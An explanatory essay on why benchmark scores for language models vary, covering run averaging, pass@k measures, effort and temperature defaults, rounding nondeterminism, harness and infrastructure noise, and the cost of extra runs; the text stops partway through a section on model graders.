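# Few repeated runs and default inference settings: how they affect comparisons between language models on benchmarks

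## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text one small piece at a time. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside groups keep public rankings. The scores usually appear in a table with one number per model. That number is often an average over a few complete runs of the benchmark, commonly three, at the provider's default settings. How well such a table supports the claim that one model is better than another depends on how the scores were produced.

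### From single answers to an average

Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, and a program marks the model's answers against a key. Others consist of practical tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has 500 tasks, each an issue (typically a bug report) from a popular open-source Python project. The model edits the project's code. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the edit passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others.

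A language model on its own only takes in text or images and outputs text, so another program, called the harness, has to give it the tasks. The harness prompts the model, runs the commands and searches the model requests, returns the results and scores the final answer. Anthropic divides it into an evaluation harness, which assigns and scores the tasks, and an agent harness (some papers say scaffold), which lets the model act. Anthropic says a test of an agent is always a test of "the harness and the model working together".

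An attempt is one try at one task, which much of the testing literature calls a trial. A run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advice for outside testers from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends several attempts per question to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much the answers vary.

Take a toy benchmark of four tasks, and a model that attempts it in three runs (1 for solved, 0 for failed):

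| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/3 |
| Score | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Each run's score is the share of tasks the model solved in that run. The number that goes into a published table is the mean of the three run scores, here 50%. Averaging down the right-hand column, task by task, gives the same 50%. With $N$ tasks, $m$ runs, $r_j$ for the score of run $j$ and $c_i$ for the number of runs in which the model solved task $i$,

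$$\bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m}.$$

Scores vary more between runs when there are only four tasks, but they also vary on a full benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several models ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One of them, DeepSWE-preview, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between runs.

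### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature is a number $T$ that controls how widely the draw ranges. The software divides every score $z_i$ by $T$ before it computes the probabilities:

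$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A small $T$ makes likely tokens even more likely relative to unlikely ones, and a large $T$ does the opposite, but neither changes their ranking. Neo4j, a database company with online courses on AI, gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1, "spaceman" has a 66.5% chance of being picked and "friend" has a 9.0% chance. The figures are 86.7% and 1.6% at temperature 0.5, and 50.6% and 18.6% at temperature 2.

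A model can start its answer to the same question with a different word and end up at a different solution. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model pick the top-scoring token every time, doesn't fully prevent this. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns developers who relied on temperature 0 that it "never guaranteed identical outputs", and Claude Opus models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature except the default.

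### What the tester can set

Most leading models now reason through a problem before they answer it, and this reasoning also uses tokens. Users often can't see these reasoning tokens but still pay for them. OpenAI says a problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on its complexity.

How much reasoning a model does depends partly on its effort setting, which has labels such as low, medium, high and max. The setting influences how many tokens a model uses but doesn't guarantee a particular number. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On Claude models, lower effort also leads to fewer and terser tool calls. NAAIMES advises testers that higher effort generally improves performance and raises cost. The trade-off varies by subject and can be especially steep in advanced mathematics.

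An output limit caps the tokens in one response, including reasoning tokens. OpenAI warns that a model can reach this limit before producing any visible text. The harness then marks an empty answer, no matter how close the model was to a solution. A token budget caps the tokens a model can use on a whole task, which can take an agent many responses. When the budget runs out, the harness stops the attempt.

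The tester also chooses which tools the model may use, such as web search or a command line, and which harness to run it in. Any setting the tester doesn't choose takes the default value built into the provider's interface or the evaluation program. Defaults differ between models, even those from the same company.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Tables often label their average pass@1, which is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The "1" refers to that single attempt, not to the number of runs. A tester can estimate pass@1 from one run or from fifty, and Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely state how many they used.

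Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It became standard in tests of code generation, where a programmer can try ten candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced it for tasks that an agent has to get right every time.

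Task 2 in the grid above shows how much the measures can differ. The model solved it in two of three attempts, so the task's pass@1 is 2/3. Its pass@3 is 1 because at least one attempt succeeded, and its pass^3 is 0 because one failed. Over all four tasks, pass@1 is 50%, pass@3 is 75% and pass^3 is 25%.

With $n$ attempts at a task, $c$ of them successful, a tester can also estimate the measures for any $k$ up to $n$ by considering every way of choosing $k$ attempts out of the $n$:

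$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and then averaging over tasks. Task 2 has three possible pairs of attempts. Every pair contains a success, so pass@2 is 1, and one pair in three contains nothing else, so pass^2 is 1/3. There is a tempting shortcut, which is to put the measured success rate $\hat p$ straight into $1-(1-\hat p)^k$. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) demonstrated that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, and used the counting formula instead.

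A pass@3 of 1 from three attempts is still only an estimate. If the model's true chance of success on Task 2 is 2/3, three new attempts will all fail one time in 27 and all succeed eight times in 27. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, the usual calculation gives an uncertainty of zero, even though the true probability of success need not be one or zero.

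Models can rank differently depending on the measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once (pass@20), the highest share of any model, but solved only 17.60% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Three attempts are enough for a rougher version of the same check. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one class of tasks, so it either solved each of those tasks all three times or failed it all three times.

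### What a reader cannot tell from one row

Here is an invented row of the ordinary kind:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score (%), average of three runs, default settings | 70.0 | 73.0 |

Model B is three points ahead. A reader who wants to know what the three points are worth would need at least the following, and has none of it:

- The spread between runs. Model A's 70.0 could be the mean of 69.8, 70.0 and 70.2, or of 66, 70 and 74. In the second case A's best run beats B's average.
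- The number of questions. On a benchmark of 100 questions, three points are three more correct answers per run. On one of 500 they are fifteen.
- The effort that each default stands for. "Default" could mean medium for Model A and high for Model B.
- The tokens each model spent. Model B might have used five times as many as Model A. Matching effort labels would not rule this out, since a label fixes no amount.

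The spread and the number of questions help in judging how much of the difference in scores could be due to chance. Model B may have had luckier draws of tokens in these three runs, or the benchmark's makers may have happened to pick questions that suit it. More runs reduce the first kind of random variation, and more questions reduce the second.

Effort and token use are differences in settings, and collecting more data does not shrink those differences. If Model B's default gives it longer to reason and this helps, B will keep that advantage however many times the benchmark is run. The ten-run averages from Bjarnason and colleagues give an idea of how large the effects of settings can be. In one harness, on the same 500 tasks, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while individual runs at each temperature typically differed from their average by only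 about one point. Another model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in a different one.

The machine that runs a benchmark can also count as a setting. Anthropic ran one Claude model through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks on the command line, at six levels of computing resources, keeping the harness and the tasks the same. Success rates rose as the resource limits were loosened. Under the strictest limit, a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

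A thousand runs of Models A and B at their default settings would measure B's lead on these questions to within a small fraction of a point. The gap would look more solid, but the runs would not show how much of it comes from the models and how much from the defaults.

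## Why tables average few runs and keep default settings

Most testers run a benchmark one to ten times for a published table. They seem to choose the number by budget and custom more often than by calculating how many runs the comparison needs.

### How many runs, and at which settings

Companies publish a system card with a new model, a long document covering its abilities and risks. The standard setup in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is an average of five runs, with effort raised from its default to max and temperature and the other sampling settings left at their defaults. Anthropic used the same setup earlier for Claude Mythos Preview and later for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

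Individual tests often depart from the standard five runs. The table below compares some of them with what outside testers do. The two rows for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, describe what it did in fall 2025. Proximal is the company that developed FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering tasks.

| Benchmark | Tester | Tasks | Runs | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
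| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | Anthropic | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Proximal | 34 | 5 | 170 |
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Anthropic | 49 | 4 | 196 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | public leaderboard | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Anthropic | 70 | 10 to 12 | 700 to 840 |
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | Artificial Analysis | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| CritPT-Corrected (physics) | Anthropic | 71 | 16 | 1,136 |
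| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Artificial Analysis | about 12,000 | 1 | about 12,000 |

Short benchmarks tend to get more runs, which makes sense because each answer has a larger effect on the score. One answer moves a run's score by more than three points on AIME, which has 30 questions, but by less than a hundredth of a point on MMLU-Pro. Testers follow this rule loosely, though, and give ArXivMath, with 49 problems, four runs and SWE-bench Verified, with ten times as many tasks, five.

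Three runs are common for agents, whose attempts cost the most. The Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard and DMAIC-Bench, the test of analytical work described above, both use three. Models in the same chart can also have different numbers of runs. Anthropic compares its ArXivMath results with two scores from the leaderboard of MathArena, which maintains the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 65.99%. The first score is 170 correct answers out of 196, or four runs over 49 problems. The second is 97 out of 147, or three runs, since no whole number of correct answers out of 196 gives 65.99%.

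A "five" in a methods note does not always refer to five runs. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic had a grading model mark each report five times, which averages out inconsistency in the grading but not in the writing. On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from scratch, the same card gives scores after five "episodes". Each episode continues from the code the previous one produced, so the five are stages of a single long attempt.

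More effort doesn't always raise the score, and for some tests Anthropic makes an exception and reports the score from whichever effort level did best. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 command-line tasks, it reports 44.4% for Opus 5 at xhigh, the level just below max, and notes that the model scored 43% at max, a difference within the noise. It also reports GPT-5.6 Sol's best result, 37.5% at max effort. Cognition runs FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, at five effort levels, and each model's headline score is its highest of the five.

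Choosing the best level after seeing the scores tends to inflate the reported score. Even if all five levels were equally good, their measured scores would differ by chance, and the highest would on average be above the true value. This bias is larger when each level has fewer runs, and it is larger for a model with five levels to choose from than for a model with one.

Outsiders cannot use some settings. For one set of results on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts on the web, Anthropic ran Opus 5 with an effort configuration that it never released.

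### What another run costs

The bill for a comparison is a product of five numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \text{models} \times \text{settings} \times \text{tasks} \times \text{runs} \times \text{price per attempt}.$$

Suppose Models A and B from the invented row above are tested on a benchmark of 500 short questions. If each attempt uses 5,000 output tokens at 20 dollars per million, it costs 10 cents. Three runs of both models at one setting then cost 2 × 1 × 500 × 3 × 0.10, or 300 dollars.

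Agents cost far more, because they read files, run commands and try again. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured the price of tasks on its own benchmark. In the results that Anthropic reproduces, Claude Fable 5.1 cost 3.53 dollars per task at medium effort and GPT-5.6 Sol cost 5.69 dollars at max. With 5 dollars as a round figure, the comparison of A and B costs 15,000 dollars, and it grows quickly from there:

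| Comparison on 500 tasks | Attempts | Short questions, 10 cents each (dollars) | Agent tasks, 5 dollars each (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models, 1 setting, 3 runs | 3,000 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 8 models, 1 setting, 3 runs | 12,000 | 1,200 | 60,000 |
| 8 models, 5 settings, 3 runs | 60,000 | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| 8 models, 5 settings, 10 runs | 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last two rows are somewhat too high if the price per attempt is for a high effort setting, because low effort costs less. On FrontierBench, Anthropic found that Opus 5 used 64% fewer output tokens at low effort than at xhigh. Even so, a university group could afford everything in the short-question column but very little in the agent column.

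Real evaluations cost similar amounts. Sun and colleagues (October 2026), who studied how reasoning settings change scores, spent roughly 7,500 dollars on running models and could still afford only one run of each agentic task. At 5 dollars an attempt, that sum buys 1,500 attempts, enough for three runs of a single model at a single setting on 500 tasks. Artificial Analysis, a larger evaluator, faces the same problem with every release. Its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a cost of 8,708 dollars for running that one model through the company's ten-benchmark Intelligence Index at max effort. The model generated 260 million output tokens, which account for about 5,200 dollars of the total at its list price.

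Time, like money, can limit the number of runs. Anthropic notes that the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a FrontierSWE task. Five attempts at each of 34 tasks could take up to 3,400 hours per model, or about 20 weeks if run one after another. Testers run them in parallel, but each attempt needs its own machine for most of a day.

When the product is too large, the tester has to cut one of the five numbers. Leaving out a model makes the table visibly less useful, and leaving out tasks changes the benchmark, so the scores can't be compared with anyone else's. Cutting ten runs to three, or testing one setting instead of five, leaves the table looking the same. I suspect this explains much of current practice, although testers rarely give it as a reason.

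Evaluators can also reasonably stop early when more runs would add little precision. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic made 10 to 12 runs per model and still reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. On two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty came from the benchmark's selection of tasks.

### Three to five seeds

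Researchers were averaging results over a few runs before chatbots existed. This was already customary in deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, for example to play a video game. Training depends on random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. Researchers would train the program from scratch perhaps three to five times, using a different seed each time, and report the average. Each repetition could take days of computing.

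Henderson, Islam, Bachman and colleagues (2018) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* that an average over a few runs can mislead. They trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms. A paper comparing five runs of an old method with five of a new one could therefore report an improvement even if the new method were no better.

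Three years later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer, Castro and colleagues (2021) blamed the small number of runs on the field's move to benchmarks that need a lot of computing, beginning with a collection of Atari games. For a set of these games, they made 100 training runs per game with each of several algorithms, then repeatedly drew small batches from the pool to see what a paper with only a few runs would have reported. The headline scores varied enough between batches to put some published claims of progress in doubt. Since many groups lacked the computing power for 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues asked researchers to publish a range of uncertainty with the few runs they had.

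People who test language models seem to have inherited from reinforcement learning the habit of averaging a few runs. There, each run meant training a new program. Repeating a language benchmark means asking a finished model the same questions again, which costs a few dollars or tens of dollars when the questions are short. Expense is still a good reason to limit runs of agent benchmarks, but a weak one for exam-style benchmarks. The average also describes less than it did in reinforcement learning, because three runs of Model A measure only the model its developer released, not how a second model trained by the same recipe would have scored.

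### The case for defaults

Many testers leave the effort setting at its default for decent reasons, the simplest being that most users do the same. Someone choosing a model for an office wants to know how it will perform there, and few office workers will change the setting. A score at max effort could reflect a slower and more expensive product than the one they will use.

Default settings also protect the evaluator from accusations of favouritism. If a tester who knows Model B well tries several effort levels, prompts and token limits and keeps the best, but runs Model A with its defaults, Model B gains an advantage from the tester's work. Tuning both models equally would be fair, but it is harder than leaving both at their defaults, because equal tuning is difficult to define and multiplies the number of settings in the cost formula.

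The use of default settings is also easy to check. A second tester who sends the same questions without any optional settings should get the same configuration, as long as the provider hasn't changed the defaults. Sometimes testers have no alternative to the default, as with temperature on recent Claude Opus models.

### The case against

A model can have more than one default configuration, so a test with default settings doesn't necessarily measure "what most users get." Claude Opus 4.7, for example, has an "adaptive thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it answers. According to allthings.how, this mode is off unless a developer turns it on, so a tester who sends questions to the API without changing any settings measures the model without it. People who use the model inside a coding tool get the default settings chosen by the tool's maker. A table labeled only "default" could refer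 to either configuration.

A further objection is that each provider chooses its own default by weighing the quality of answers against their price and the time users wait, and its compromise may not resemble a rival's. With Opus 5.5, for example, the cost comparison depends on the effort level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 "on typical workloads". According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the saving holds at default effort, but at max effort the new model costs more than the old one.

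The token price fell by only 20%, so to cost 40% less at default effort, Opus 5.5 has to use about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 5 (0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75). To cost more at max effort, it has to use over a quarter more (1 / 0.80 = 1.25). These figures assume a similar mix of input and output tokens, but the new model clearly uses fewer tokens at default effort and more at max. Comparing scores at default effort therefore gives it less text to work with than Opus 5, and comparing them at max gives it more. Both comparisons are valid and answer different questions, but a buyer can't get the max-effort score at the default-effort price.

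Providers can also change a default setting or what it does. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the effort setting introduced with that model defaulted to high, the top of three levels, above medium and low. Opus 5 has five levels, with xhigh and max above high, so high is now the middle one. A setting can also change slightly without getting a new label. Anthropic reports a score of 85.8% for Opus 5 on MCP Atlas, a test of working with many software tools, but warns that effort settings "may have changed slightly" in the version it sells, so some scores may not be exactly reproducible.

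Maier (2026) takes this worry further in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, arguing that the quality of a model that runs on its seller's computers depends partly on a setting that the seller controls and the buyer cannot see. Maier objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparison on its launch page for Opus 5.5, but does not accuse the company of dishonesty and credits the page for comparing the model with Anthropic's own previous one rather than a weaker competitor. The same reasoning applies to outside tests at default settings, because a provider could raise the default effort level before evaluators test the model and lower it later to save money. None of the evidence here suggests that any company has done so, but later testers cannot check unless the default-effort score was reported with a date and a named level.

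Scores at default settings are good evidence of how a product performs on a given day, but poor evidence of which of two models is more capable, because they partly reflect a commercial decision about what the defaults should be.

### When both kinds of score share a table

Developers have a strong incentive to show their own models at their best, and Anthropic does so by evaluating its models at max effort as standard. Many outside evaluators use default settings, but others choose an effort level and state it. For example, Artificial Analysis puts "Max Effort" in the title of its entry for Opus 5.5, and Proximal runs every model on FrontierSWE at maximum effort.

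Launch tables mix the two kinds of score because a developer seldom tests its rivals on everything. In its cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic takes competitors' figures from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards. "Five trials at max effort" therefore describes only Anthropic's column. Each figure in a rival's column was produced with its own number of runs, effort level and harness.

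How much this matters depends on the source of the rival's score. If each developer supplies its own best result, the table at least compares best results with each other, and using the rival's own figure can favor the rival. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic reported OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.4, 75.1%, and noted that OpenAI had used a specialized harness. When Anthropic tested GPT-5.4 itself under the benchmark's normal limits, it got 68.3%. Mythos Preview scored 82%, so it led by about 7 points using OpenAI's figure and about 14 using Anthropic's.

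The comparison is worse when a developer tests its own model at max effort and an outsider tests the other at the default. Suppose Model B's 73.0 came from its developer at max effort, and Model A's 70.0 came from a public leaderboard at the default setting. If extra effort helps on this benchmark, the three-point lead overstates B's advantage, and A might beat B if its tester raised the setting. The error predictably favours the company that compiled the table.

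Unequal effort levels do little harm when the scores aren't used to rank models. To check whether models had memorized the answers to a test about scientific charts, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at max effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at its default level, which was high, and GPT-5.4 Pro at high. It compared each model's score on the original questions with its score on altered ones at the same effort. A ranking based on these scores would not control for effort.

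A tester can partly check whether scores from two sources are comparable by running a model that already has a published score. Anthropic did this for the USAMO proofs. MathArena had measured 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's own setup gave 42.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the public leaderboard lists Opus 5 at 51.8% and Fable 5 at 44.5%, while Anthropic measured 52.3% and 42.0%. Anthropic's result is half a point higher for Opus 5 and two and a half points lower for Fable 5, and it attributes these differences to noise. Such a check can expose a large mismatch between two setups, but it cannot be used to correct a rival's score, because a change of harness or effort that lowers one model's score by five points may have no effect on another's.

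## Why the same model scores differently from run to run

Anthropic attributed a two-and-a-half-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to noise, and a gap of that size is not unusual for an agent benchmark. The model's random choice of tokens explains part of such a gap. The servers that run the model, the tools and machines the agent works with, how the answers are graded, and which company hosts the model can also add to it.

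### Random draws

The random choice of tokens affects the score only when it changes whether the model solves a task. Nearly every line of reasoning leads to the right answer on an easy task, and none does on a task the model can't solve, so most of the variation between runs comes from tasks it solves only some of the time.

Many of a benchmark's tasks can have different outcomes from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five identical runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 test scenarios. GLM-5.1 passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others. Even so, the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the average) of only 0.94 points, because gains on some scenarios offset losses on others.

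A tester can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, if the provider allows it, but this can also change how well the model works. DeepSWE-preview, for example, lost 11 points at temperature 0. The tester can also fix the random seed, which repeats the same random numbers in each run. However, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed doesn't prevent small numerical differences in the model's probabilities, so results can still vary.

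### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Those numerical differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

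Language models often run in a number format called BF16, which keeps fewer than three decimal digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces how rounding leads to a different answer:

1. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is at that moment.
2. To compute the next token, the model has to add up long lists of numbers. With a large batch, each core of the chip can take whole lists and add each one from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a list between several cores and then add their partial sums.
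3. Splitting a list changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The scores of the candidate tokens shift very slightly.
4. Usually the top token stays on top. If two tokens are almost level, the shift can swap them, and at temperature 0 the software then picks the other one.
5. The model continues from a different text, and the two answers drift apart.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% as the next word and "have" 43.91%. In a second run, after the same preceding text, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

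The two groups disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one multiplication on a chip 1,000 times and got identical results, which would not happen if thread scheduling were the cause. It therefore attributes the changes to varying batch size. If that is right, the answers a tester gets at temperature 0 depend on how many other customers are using the server.

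Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues ran small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the BF16 number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, or almost three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it was 1.04 points. Models that answered without long reasoning varied less, with a standard deviation of about two points on AIME, probably because shorter answers have fewer places where two tokens can tie for most likely. With FP32, a format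 that keeps about seven decimal digits, the variation almost disappeared.

Yuan and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that rounding adds noise when testers sample at random and average many runs. When they averaged 64 runs on AIME, the same reasoning model's score varied across machine setups by 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. If rounding were the cause, the score should have varied less in FP32, which is more precise. Ordinary sampling noise could explain both figures.

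Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can remove the rounding problem, but the model then runs more slowly. Using FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical, but in a speed test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. Customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT can't do either.

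Results on agent tasks still vary a lot at temperature 0. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, includes two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0 under the same conditions. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%. If each of the 113 changes were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the number of tasks passed would typically differ by about $\sqrt{113}\approx 11$, or 1.1 percentage points. The real difference is probably larger, because tasks in the same software project can fail together. In one project, the model passed 25% of the tasks in the first set and none in the second.

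### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published a much larger measurement. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B further trained for programming; and Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral. They ran each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the developer's suggested setting. Ten runs of 500 tasks for each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 attempts, which used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls.

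Depending on the configuration, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations, in points, were:

| Model (suggested temperature) | Harness | At the suggested temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
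| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six rows, and in four of them the spread grew. The growth may be partly chance, since ten runs give an estimate of the standard deviation that is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value. But the table gives no reason to expect steadier scores at temperature 0.

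To find out why, Bjarnason and colleagues located the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, this was typically the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth at temperature 1 and the 32nd at temperature 0. An agent's attempt runs to thousands of tokens, so even at temperature 0 the two attempts typically split within the first few percent and could diverge further over the rest.

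A trivial difference between two attempts can decide whether a model passes a task. In two attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, steps through the pages of a long list. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one attempt continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first, the model searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and passed.

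On a large share of the tasks, chance could decide whether a model passed. In R2E-Gym at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9% and its pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%, so it would pass about 37% of the tasks in some attempts and fail them in others. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, at its suggested temperature, the share was 27%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a gain of two or three points from single runs can be pure noise, and calculate that reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs per model.

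The researchers ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own servers and used Devstral-2 through Mistral's service. Scores varied from run to run in both setups, so hosting a model oneself doesn't remove the noise.

All three models are well behind the current leaders. A model that solves nearly every task has fewer tasks whose outcome depends on chance, but benchmark makers keep replacing tasks that have become too easy. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, reports three rounds with recent models. Tencent's Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. Across eight agents, the standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, while those in the middle swapped places.

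### Tools and machines

An agent's score can also vary because of faults outside the model. On web tasks, pages can load slowly, requests can time out and servers can return errors. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that these faults can bias a comparison as well as add noise to it, because a method that makes more calls has more chances to encounter one.

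Testers can control part of this by restoring the same starting state before each attempt. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, does so and still reports large swings. In three attempts at one task, the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. On another task, filing expenses, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The model's own choices are the likelier explanation for swings of this size, but *SaaS-Bench* goes slightly too far in concluding that the environment cannot be the cause, since a reset doesn't control how quickly pages load.

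An agent's score also depends on the computing resources available to it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic enforced that amount as a hard limit, 5.8% of attempts crashed for technical reasons. With no limit, 0.5% crashed, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

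Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6, so the agent was solving tasks it could not have solved before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out before writing any code, whereas a model that does the mathematics with basic tools can still finish. Providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on SWE-bench, where tasks need less of it.

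Whether an attempt hits a resource limit is partly luck, so these crashes also add to the noise between runs. Testers can set a generous limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 did so using Anthropic's method, and it gives every task eight hours.

The speed of the model's own service is harder to control. Anthropic has noticed, but not formally measured, that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy. Anthropic recommends running benchmarks at several times of day and on several days.

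### When a model marks the answers

A program that marks answers usually adds very little noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each combination of agent and model. They scored each finished program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. For a typical combination, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs. Retraining and rescoring the same finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents' work.

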